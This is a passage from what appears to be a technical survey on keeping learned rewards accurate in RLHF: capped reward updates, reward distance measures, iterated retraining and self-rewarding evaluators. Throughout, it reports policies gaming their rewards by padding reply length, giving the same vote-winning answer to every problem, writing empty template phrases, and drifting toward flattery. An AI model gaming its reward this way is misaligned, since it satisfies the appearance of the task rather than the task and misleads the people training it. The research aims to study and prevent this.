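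They also ran a test that is more informative about exploitation than ordinary benchmark scores. After training, they froze the learned reward function and trained a new policy on it from scratch. A reward function that works only for the policy it was trained alongside should fail this test. The table compares normalised returns for their method (TRIRL) and AIRL, an adversarial method whose reward function learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

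| Task | TRIRL, original policy | TRIRL, fresh policy | AIRL, original policy | AIRL, fresh policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

TRIRL's reward functions lost between 5% and 31% of their performance, and AIRL's lost about 80% on three of the four tasks. Diwan and colleagues attribute AIRL's losses partly to rewards that give good guidance only near the policy being trained at the time. TRIRL's reward functions were not fully robust either, even though the fresh policies were no more capable than the original ones.

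### Capping changes in predicted preferences

The same idea can apply to reward models in RLHF, which learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. It would be natural to limit how much an update changes the predicted probability that people prefer one output to another. Developers could compute the KL divergence between the new and old predictions for each pair and reject any update that exceeds a cap.

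Suppose the old model predicts that 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Moving the prediction to 90% is a change of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 nats. A cap of 0.02 nats per update stops the first update near 79%. If the new data are right, the model reaches 90% on its third update. If they come from a fault in data collection that affects only one update, the cap limits the error to about 9 percentage points instead of 20.

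A penalty is easier to train with than a hard cap. Developers could add λ times a KL divergence to the reward model's usual loss, measured from the old predictions to the new ones. If the old prediction for A is 70% and 90% of new votes favour A, the loss is lowest at a new prediction of (0.9 + 0.7λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, successive updates move the prediction to 80%, 85% and 87.5%. The penalty slows the change, but the prediction still approaches 90%. Averaging successive reward models slows the change in a similar way.

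Predicted preferences barely change when an already large score gap grows. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit six points above an ordinary reply, and an update raises the gap to nine. The predicted preference for the exploit moves only from 99.75% to 99.99%, a change of 0.002 nats, which is well below the cap. But the policy trains on the scores themselves, and with a KL weight of 1, the three extra points multiply the exploit's odds by 20.

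The sigmoid reward described in the previous section would close this gap, because the policy then trains on the predicted probability of beating a reference reply. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is at most 0.02, that probability can't change by more than 0.1. The cap on predictions therefore also limits each change in reward, as long as the cap covers the pairs used to compute the reward.

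### How capped updates add up

Limiting each update doesn't limit the total change, just as small policy steps compound when developers keep resetting the reference policy. Suppose every update lowers the 70% prediction as far as the 0.02 cap allows. Over seven updates, the prediction falls to 61%, 51%, 41%, 31%, 22%, 14% and 8%, and the third update reverses the preference. The divergences of the seven steps add up to 0.14 nats, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 0.87 nats.

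The total is so much larger because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce about a hundred times as much divergence from the start as one step. Tightening the cap a lot therefore gains relatively little time. With a cap of 0.0002, a hundredth of the original, the preference reverses after about 21 updates instead of three.

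Whether steps accumulate this way depends on what causes them. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which random training noise made a network's internal representations drift roughly in proportion to the square root of time. If each update moves a score by 0.1 in a random direction, 100 updates typically move it by about 1 point. The same updates move it by 10 points if biased feedback always pushes it in one direction. A policy that influences its own feedback is likely to cause this one-directional drift.

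Developers can also cap the total change from the original model. Moving a prediction from 70% to 50% is a change of 0.087 nats, so a total cap below that preserves the order of every pair on which the original model was at least 70% confident. Alternatively, an overseer can periodically approve a new starting point. With a cap of 0.02 nats per update, the overseer would need to check at least every two updates to see a 70% preference weakening before it reverses.

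All of these caps apply only to the outputs on which developers measure them. An average cap is even weaker because it allows large changes to a few pairs, which may be all an update needs to help one exploit. If the average over 1,000 pairs must stay below 0.02 nats, about 20 of the pairs can go from 70% to 5% as long as the others don't change.

Measuring a reward update on the policy's latest outputs keeps the test relevant, but it can miss older failures. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem when a language model learns to imitate a stronger one and a learned reward distinguishes the two models' answers. If the reward trains only on the imitator's latest answers, it can stop detecting earlier faults that the imitator could still produce. The paper proposes mixing in a pool of recent comparisons. If half of the imitator's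 answers in the reward's training data come from the pool, a change in the imitator immediately affects that data only half as much as usual. Developers could test a distance cap on a similar mixture.

The policy may also produce new kinds of output after an update has passed the cap. It can help to limit how fast the reward changes as its inputs change. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this for its shaping reward, a learned addition to the main reward. The inputs are numerical representations of the prompt and the reply. If they come from the policy, they shift during training, and the reward for the same reply can shift too. The paper removes this source of drift by taking them from a frozen copy of the model. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the shaping reward was 0.002. But freezing the inputs doesn't limit changes to the shaping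 function itself.

When answers can be checked, developers can directly measure whether a reward stays accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a language-model judge's confidence with the answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy produced in a training run. The judge stayed fixed, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no exploitation for an update to correct. Such a check is better evidence of accuracy than a small change from the previous reward function, but it isn't available for open-ended questions.

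### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The change in a reward model's parameters is the easiest distance to compute, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's scores change. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network can move the parameters a long way without changing any score, and a small change to the last layer can alter every score.

Comparing scores is better, but it can also mislead. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

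Researchers have therefore designed distances that ignore changes with no effect on the ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC, which removes the effect of potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.98 and 1 for exact opposites. In the paper's experiments, this distance predicted how well a policy trained on a learned reward would do, even in unfamiliar environments.

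STARC distances compare two reward functions by putting both into a standard form, rescaling them to the same size, and measuring the remaining difference. They use information about how the environment responds to actions, and they ignore redistributions of reward among possible next states that leave each action's average reward unchanged. The distance is zero only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

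Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss when one reward function replaces the other, and that EPIC gives no such guarantee. In 49,152 comparisons across random environments with 32 states, the correlation with actual losses was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for STARC. STARC distances also obey the triangle inequality, so 100 updates of at most 0.01 each can't move the reward function more than 1 from where it began, whereas KL divergence offers no comparable guarantee.

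But EPIC and STARC don't account for the scale of the rewards, which matters in RLHF. The table compares three measures for a reward model that initially gives a careful reply 2 points, a flattering reply 1 and an empty reply 0. The last column is calculated with the EPIC formula, weighting the three replies equally.

| Update | New scores | Largest score change | Largest KL for any pair | EPIC distance |
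|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five to every score | 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Double every score | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Shrink every score to 1% | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.98 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Swap careful and flattering | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

Adding five produces the largest score change even though it is harmless, while swapping the top two replies produces the smallest and does the most obvious damage. EPIC detects the swap, but both EPIC and STARC give zero for adding five, doubling and shrinking. Doubling has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty, and shrinking leaves almost no signal to train on. A developer worried about a reward function that gradually stops distinguishing good outputs from bad ones therefore shouldn't rely on either distance alone. The KL divergence between predictions handles all four cases sensibly, although it misses growth in gaps that are already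 very large.

Distances between reward functions are also hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero, because sampling noise always adds to the estimate. A reward with an extra, misleading target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and a reversed one 1.71. The estimates were in the right order, so they could help an overseer decide which updates to examine first, but a fixed cap of 0.5 would have rejected even the harmless change.

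### Reward limits for language models

Trust regions are already common in training language models, but they limit changes to the policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard approach, which improves a surrogate objective while keeping the new policy close to the current one. *TROLL* (2025) applies the limit to every token (a word or word fragment). If the new probabilities have moved too far from the old ones, it replaces them with the closest probabilities within a KL limit.

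Chen and colleagues left reward models for language models to future work. No published study since then seems to have applied TRRO or PIRO to such reward models, or capped the KL divergence between successive preference models. The robot experiments provide little evidence about how such a cap would work on human comparisons, because they used fixed demonstrations that the policy could not influence.

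*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model after every k policy updates. It keeps each new policy near the previous one but does not limit how far the reward model can change. Each time it switches reward models, it discards the value function, the network that predicts future reward, because the old predictions no longer apply. With a small k, the policy spends much of its training guided by a value function that has only just started to learn.

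Capping how much each update changes the rewards might reduce the retraining that the value function needs afterward. If the rewards change only slightly, the true values of a given policy also change only slightly, so the old value function would still be a good starting point. Developers could then update the reward model in many small steps instead of a few large ones and correct an exploit sooner after it appears.

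## Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs

A cap on reward updates limits the damage a bad update can do, but whether an update improves the reward depends on the judgments used to make it. Developers usually keep a reward model accurate by collecting new judgments of the policy's latest outputs from a source the policy doesn't control. That source can be people, a much larger model, expert demonstrations or an automatic check of answers. An evaluator that adapts without outside labels has no such source to keep it accurate.

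### The loop

Iterated RLHF repeats the steps of ordinary RLHF, with each policy supplying the outputs for the next reward model:

1. Sample pairs of replies from the latest policy.
2. Have an outside judge pick the better reply in each pair.
3. Combine these comparisons with all, some or none of those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the result.
5. Choose a policy to start from, such as the base policy or the latest one.
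6. Train it against the new reward model, with a KL penalty.
7. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The first reward model is least reliable at high scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the training data, which come from an initial policy whose outputs rarely deserve a high score. Comparisons between a better policy's outputs add training data in that range.

How much new comparisons help with a particular exploit depends on timing. Suppose a policy starts out using an exploit once in a thousand replies, and each day of training multiplies the exploit's odds by ten. The reward model can learn from a pair that the exploit is worse than an ordinary reply only if the pair contains one of each. The table shows the number of such pairs in a batch of 1,000.

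| Day | Exploit's share of replies | Useful pairs, both replies from the current policy | Useful pairs, one reply from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 9% | 165 | 92 |
| 3 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 91% | 165 | 908 |
| 5 | 99% | 20 | 989 |

On day 1, the reward model has almost no evidence of the exploit to learn from. Evidence is just as scarce by day 5, because the policy has nearly stopped producing ordinary replies. Pairing each new reply with one from the base policy solves the shortage on day 5 but not on day 1, so a developer who wants to catch the exploit before it spreads has to search for it.

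### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of overoptimisation in this loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each of four rounds, they gathered comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They varied three design choices and ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

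| Choice | Options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| How to combine reward models | Latest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to start the policy | The base policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The base policy |

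Retraining clearly helped. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy. In the fourth round, with restarts from the base policy, it stayed positive at such distances whichever comparisons the reward model learned from. Most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation also remained that average scores did not show. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two separated again at high divergence in every round.

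Keeping all past comparisons gave the largest benefit, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round it also used four times as much data. With the amount of data held constant, a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Old comparisons therefore seem to have helped in this experiment mainly by adding data, and less by keeping the reward model trained against earlier exploits.

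Combining reward models worked less well than keeping all the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging scores nor averaging parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or the lowest score was, by the fourth round, almost as good as keeping all the data. Both methods require running every past reward model during training.

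Policies that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had lost the variety that further training needs. Starting each round from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point improved results from round to round on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover. The KL penalty in this method measured distance from the blended starting policy, so it did little to keep the policy close to the base.

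Restarting from the base policy avoids these problems, because the corrected reward model then trains a policy that has never learned the exploit. But each round discards the previous round's policy training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

Unlike most judges, the gold model applied the same standard in every round, and the policy couldn't influence it. It also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The results therefore show that retraining helps with distribution shift, but not what happens when the judge makes mistakes that a policy can exploit.

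### Labels from answer checks

In mathematics, a program can often check an answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to update a reward model alongside the policy at every training step. The reward model takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with this method and, for comparison, with a fixed copy of the same reward model. With the fixed copy, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly 1.0. With joint updating, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives the final results, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

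| Reward used in training | 500 mathematics problems | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Rule-based answer check | 57.6% | 57.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% |
| Jointly updated reward model | 58.1% | 58.0% |

(Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.9% for the fixed reward model, which doesn't match their five scores.)

The answer check is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, mostly because it couldn't read answers in unusual formats. For each question, Cooper therefore labels one of the policy's accepted solutions as the good example. To get a bad example, it prompts an assistant model to rewrite that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and repeats the prompt until the check rejects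 the result. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewrite.

Both members of a pair share much of their style, so training on them does little to make the reward model reward style. But the pairs never include the policy's own failed solutions, so the reward model learns nothing directly about an exploit that appears only in wrong solutions. Cooper still stopped the collapse, so this gap did no visible harm in these runs.

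The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, which suggests that constant updating didn't make it forget. But that benchmark is nearly useless as a test for exploitability, because the fixed reward model scored 89.4% on it and still failed badly in training.

Joint updating beat the answer check by only half a percentage point on average. Where a good check exists, the check alone provides most of the benefit. Cooper would help more where a check confirms some good outputs but misses many others. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Cooper needs a checking tool for each domain and that training two models together adds computation.

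### Labels from demonstrations

Expert demonstrations can anchor the reward model when nobody can check the answers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs, and rewarded the policy for outputs it classified as demonstrations. The classifier used only eight features of each reply: another model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, a rough breakdown of topics, and length. Its coefficients are easy to read, so the researchers could see how the policy exploited it.

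The demonstrations were 4,000 replies that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children, and the 3-billion-parameter policy had already learned to imitate them. When the researchers froze the classifier, the policy's average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned to associate length with expertise. For adult users, its length terms alone made the estimated odds that a reply was a demonstration about ten times higher at 1,480 tokens than at 574.

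By the end, a random demonstration outscored a random policy output only 8% of the time. Perfect imitation would have given 50%, so by this measure the policy's outputs had become more expert-like than the experts' own demonstrations.

Refitting the classifier on recent outputs suppressed the exploit. Reply length stayed near 648 tokens, and demonstrations outscored policy outputs about 54% of the time. An AI judge then compared each policy with the model before any of this training. The policy trained by imitation alone won 79% of decided comparisons. Further training lowered this to 58% with the frozen reward and raised it to 86% with the refitted reward.

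Removing length from the features was simpler and worked almost as well. The frozen reward then reached 84% and the refitted one 85%, so refitting had helped mainly because length was easy to exploit. Wiliński and colleagues could find and remove length because they had only eight features, but a neural reward model has no list of features to inspect.

This kind of reward also becomes less informative as training succeeds, because a classifier that can't separate the policy's outputs from the demonstrations gives them all nearly the same score. That is the right outcome if the policy now matches the demonstrations, but it also happens if the policy differs from them in ways the eight features don't capture. Developers need some other test to tell these cases apart. The reward also doesn't encourage the policy to surpass the demonstrations, which here came from another language model.

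### Reusing written critiques

Fresh human judgments are expensive, and a written explanation can be reused more often than a vote. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two replies by writing a critique and then choosing one. A correct choice is weak evidence of good reasoning, because guessing succeeds half the time. The researchers found that roughly 20–30% of leading models' correct choices were based on flawed critiques.

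Their remedy is to reward a critique for making the same main points as a human critique of the same two replies. Another language model measures the overlap. People write each human critique once, and the model can use it to grade any number of new critiques as the policy changes.

Only part of the training data had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. When MetaRM was fixed, its accuracy declined as the policy's critiques changed during training. Updating it at every step on examples with human critiques kept it accurate. Within the dataset that supplied the critiques, the results were close to those from using human critiques for every example. With the scoring running in parallel, the whole method lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

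The overlap measure can also be exploited. Rewarding a critique only for covering the human's points tended to produce reward hacking, presumably because a long list of complaints will cover most of them. The researchers used a measure that also penalises extra points. In a small test, the model that measured overlap agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 42 of 49 critiques, so it still makes errors that a policy could exploit.

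### Updating after every batch

Developers can also shorten the rounds until the policy and reward model change almost together. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested several schedules for a 9-billion-parameter policy. The offline version gathered all its comparisons from the initial policy. The periodic version retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, each time keeping all the data and restarting both models, much like the best design in Wolf and colleagues' study. The online version updated both models after every 64 comparisons and never restarted them.

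The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one, and adding active exploration to the online version gave the best results. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 replies, and 100 small networks estimated how likely each reply was to beat each of the others. The judge then compared the pair on which these estimates varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version matched offline training on 200,000.

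Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both options cost performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with what they call an affirmative nudge. Their algorithm changes the probability of a reply in proportion to

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this reply beats the other one in its pair, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. If p is 0.9 for the better reply, the signals without a nudge are +0.4 and −0.4. With a nudge of 0.08, they become +0.48 and −0.32.

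Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the collapse but don't explain it. One plausible cause is that making a common reply less likely also makes replies that nobody compared more likely. Suppose a policy gives a poor reply 60% of the time, a better one 10% of the time and various others 30% of the time. An update without the nudge might shift these shares to 28%, 34% and 38%, so the other replies gain eight points although no judge has seen them. With the nudge and the same step size, they gain only about three points, because the nudge favours replies the policy has sampled over those it hasn't. Over thousands of updates, this difference could determine whether the policy drifts into untested text.

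The nudge stabilises the policy's training but doesn't make the reward more accurate. As in Wolf and colleagues' study, a larger reward model supplied both the feedback and the final scores. But the method continued from the latest policy throughout, an approach that had failed in that study. The two findings are compatible because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps between reward models, long enough for the policy to overoptimise. Updates after every 64 comparisons can correct an exploit while ordinary replies are still common.

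### Retraining in production

Companies have used the loop with real people for years. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early version, which collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the outputs varied. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained this way to one trained on a fixed dataset. The first test of the two policies was imperfect because the new one also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

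*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds of this retraining with an agent that followed people's instructions to build towers, adding the second round's data to the first's. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that repeated retraining significantly improves models, although neither Anthropic nor Meta had released all its data and training details.

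The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared replies, and the team added each new batch of comparisons to the reward model's training data. The table gives the share of annotators' choices that successive reward models predicted correctly in written-out conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

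| Latest training batch | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did poorly on batches it hadn't seen, even when the next batch arrived less than a month later. Training on the new batch raised accuracy on it to between 72% and 74%, and accuracy on older batches barely fell. In live conversations with annotators, the pattern was similar but accuracy was lower, and close to chance on unseen batches.

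In a test on real users, training the policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions.

Even so, version 12 overfitted its reward. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them 43.7% of the time. Among real users, engagement breadth barely grew and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and keeps win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a reward about 0.6 points higher than the previous version's. The next three versions followed this rule and did better, but a single failure is weak evidence for the exact threshold.

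Nie and colleagues used predicted user reactions only to help choose examples for the policy to imitate. They decided against training directly on the predictions because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and rarely rewarded a useful clarifying question. The same weakness in user feedback contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

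Retraining the reward model couldn't fix problems that originated elsewhere. When the team removed every emoji before scoring replies, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversation. The team therefore began cleaning the prompts as well.

The project ran week-long tests on randomly assigned users, an outside check that most laboratory studies lack. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, so the reward usually tracked it. But engagement was also the project's goal, and it may be a poor proxy for what users would want on reflection, since people can spend more time with a chatbot that is bad for them.

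### Cost, delay and forgetting

Human labour is usually the most expensive part of the loop. *RLHF Deciphered* calls it effective but expensive and time-consuming. Computation is a smaller obstacle at laboratory scale. All four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each seed and design. But if developers keep all the data and retrain from scratch each round, computation grows faster than the number of rounds. Four rounds require training on ten batches' worth of comparisons, and fifty require 1,275. Updating the existing reward model avoids most of this extra computation. The sampling methods that Wolf and colleagues tested also avoid most of it, but they gave weaker results.

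Test labels also need to be reliable enough to show whether an update helped. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on choices by single annotators, training raised accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised it by about four to six points. A developer who tests only on single annotators' choices could therefore reject a useful update or miss a harmful one because of noise.

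Delay matters because the policy can change faster than people can judge it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week. In the example at the start of this section, the exploit took over in five days, so weekly labels would have arrived too late. A developer who can't collect labels faster can slow the policy by stopping each round at a fixed KL divergence or win rate until new judgments arrive. Meta's 65% limit works this way. It doesn't require anyone to predict the next exploit, but it gives up some improvement in rounds where the reward model was still accurate.

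Forgetting is the easiest of the three problems to prevent, because developers can keep old comparisons in the training data. Deciding when to stop trusting them is harder. Suppose nine old batches favour reply A over reply B 70% of the time, and people then change their minds, so that a tenth batch favours A only 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to all ten predicts 66% and still prefers A. Giving the new batch half the total weight lowers the prediction to 50%. Using only the new batch lowers it to 30%, but loses whatever else the old batches contained.

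Nie and colleagues say their batches were compatible because the annotation guidelines barely changed. When guidelines do change, developers can relabel the old pairs that the change affects and keep the rest. This requires someone to decide which disagreements between old and new labels reflect a new standard and which reflect mistakes in the new labels.

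## Evaluators that learn from the policy they judge

The retraining methods in the previous section all relied on judgments from outside the training loop, which are slow and expensive to collect. For the hardest problems, nobody may know the right answer. Researchers have therefore built evaluators that learn mainly from the policy, using its answers, its scores for its own answers or its internal states. These methods often work well for a while, but they are also the most direct way to end up with a reward that is trivial to satisfy, because the policy helps set the standard it has to meet.

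### Rewarding agreement

The simplest self-supplied reward is agreement. The policy answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a policy gives the same answer to a problem 60% of the time. Over many samples that answer wins the vote, the average reward is 0.6, and training makes the answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that whichever answer the policy favours at the start ends up with a probability of one.

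A policy that answers "0" to every question wins every vote and earns the maximum reward, the same as a policy that solves every problem correctly. On hard problems, the constant answer is far easier to learn.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this reward on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it on each of three problem sets, having it answer 16 problems 32 times each at every step, and tested it on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's with all three training sets. For two of them, training on true answers gave about the same peak. For the third, a large and difficult set called DAPO, the peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached.

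Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same moment. The policy had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A longer run on one of the easier sets also collapsed. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, was too weak to prevent collapse. At that weight, the formula for capped rewards lets training multiply the odds between two answers by up to exp(1,000).

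Other researchers have seen the same failure. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a policy reasoned correctly through a problem but then gave "0", the answer that won votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one of the models it tested, a mathematics specialist, stayed stable under majority voting in long runs. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

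Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse through three passes over the data, presumably because solving an easy problem is about as simple as learning a trick. The third method was to collect the starting model's majority answers once and keep them as fixed labels. If the most common label applies to 3% of problems, a model that always gives that answer earns an average reward of 0.03 instead of 1. Fixed labels worked about as well as voting again at every step, so in that experiment constantly updating the labels added risk and little benefit.

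### Why voting works at first

Surprisingly, a model can learn from voting even though a vote can only return the answer the model already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. All the problems in a batch change the same parameters, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore matter only if their effects push in the same direction.

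They measure the damage by R, the size of the misdirected part of an update relative to the update that true labels would give. If errors and correct updates are equally large for a typical problem, their formula becomes

R² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Here ε is the share of wrong labels and B is the number of problems in the batch. ρ measures how well the correct updates from different problems align, and ρₑ measures the same for the errors. The table uses ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.022, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model.

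| Problems in the batch | R, unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | R, shared errors (ρₑ = 0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.43 |

Larger batches average out unrelated errors but barely reduce shared ones. In five models, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as random noise. Flipping up to 30% of true labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share according to answer length ruined it. A learned reward model, which tends to favour the same kinds of answer on every prompt, also did measurably worse than voting.

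This fits both halves of the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. Early on, the model's mistakes differ from problem to problem and mostly cancel. A template answer is the same mistake on every problem, so it doesn't cancel once it begins to win votes. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail for the same reason when a model has a widespread misconception, or when training returns to the same problems until errors build up. Their result also concerns single updates, and over a full run, training on true answers still gave better majority answers on new problems.

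### A model that marks its own work

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME), Rentschler and Roberts (2026) based the reward on an evaluator's answer to a question instead of a vote. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote a solution to a school mathematics problem. An evaluator then read the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the policy itself with its current parameters, so every update changed both.

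Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with true answers. When the researchers kept training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or they repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts liken the weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

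An evaluator that stays frozen while the policy trains isn't safe either. With two other models as frozen evaluators, accuracy also peaked and began to decline. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar result for rules about how an AI agent should carry out a task. A critic built from the same model as the policy caught every violation in one test but was useless as a training reward, and a frozen critic failed in the same way. The cause was a false-positive rate of about 6%. If 2% of attempts break a rule, such a critic flags about six attempts that broke no rule for every two that did.

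Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel of four evaluators, made up of the policy and three frozen models from other developers. The average score was smoother, but the same collapse followed because the policy found templates that most of the panel accepted.

Giving the evaluator known answers did work. When the researchers put the correct answers to 10% of the training problems in the evaluator's prompt, where the policy couldn't see them, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With answers to only 1% of the problems, accuracy fell slightly.

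A simple calculation suggests why checking so few problems can be enough. Suppose an exploit gains G in reward on each unchecked problem and loses L on each checked one. It lowers the average reward once the checked share exceeds G/(G + L). If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", and the exploit raises that probability from 90% to 99% on an unchecked problem, G is about 0.095. If an honest solution gets 99% on a checked problem and the exploit gets 0.1%, L is about 6.9. The threshold is then about 1.4%, compared with about 8% if the reward were the probability itself. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the logarithm increases the penalty for an exploit on a checked problem.

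This argument holds only if the policy can't tell which problems have known answers. That was true here, since all the problems were school mathematics problems from one collection. If the known answers covered mathematics while the rest of training consisted of essays, a policy could learn to be accurate in mathematics and write flattering, empty essays. RLME's main result doesn't test this case.

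The paper's experiment outside mathematics doesn't test it either, because all 1,600 of its reading-comprehension questions had reference answers. The experiment added RLME's reward to an ordinary check of the answer. On a separate test of whether models stick to the text they are given, the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for the check alone. However, average accuracy on the original kinds of question fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

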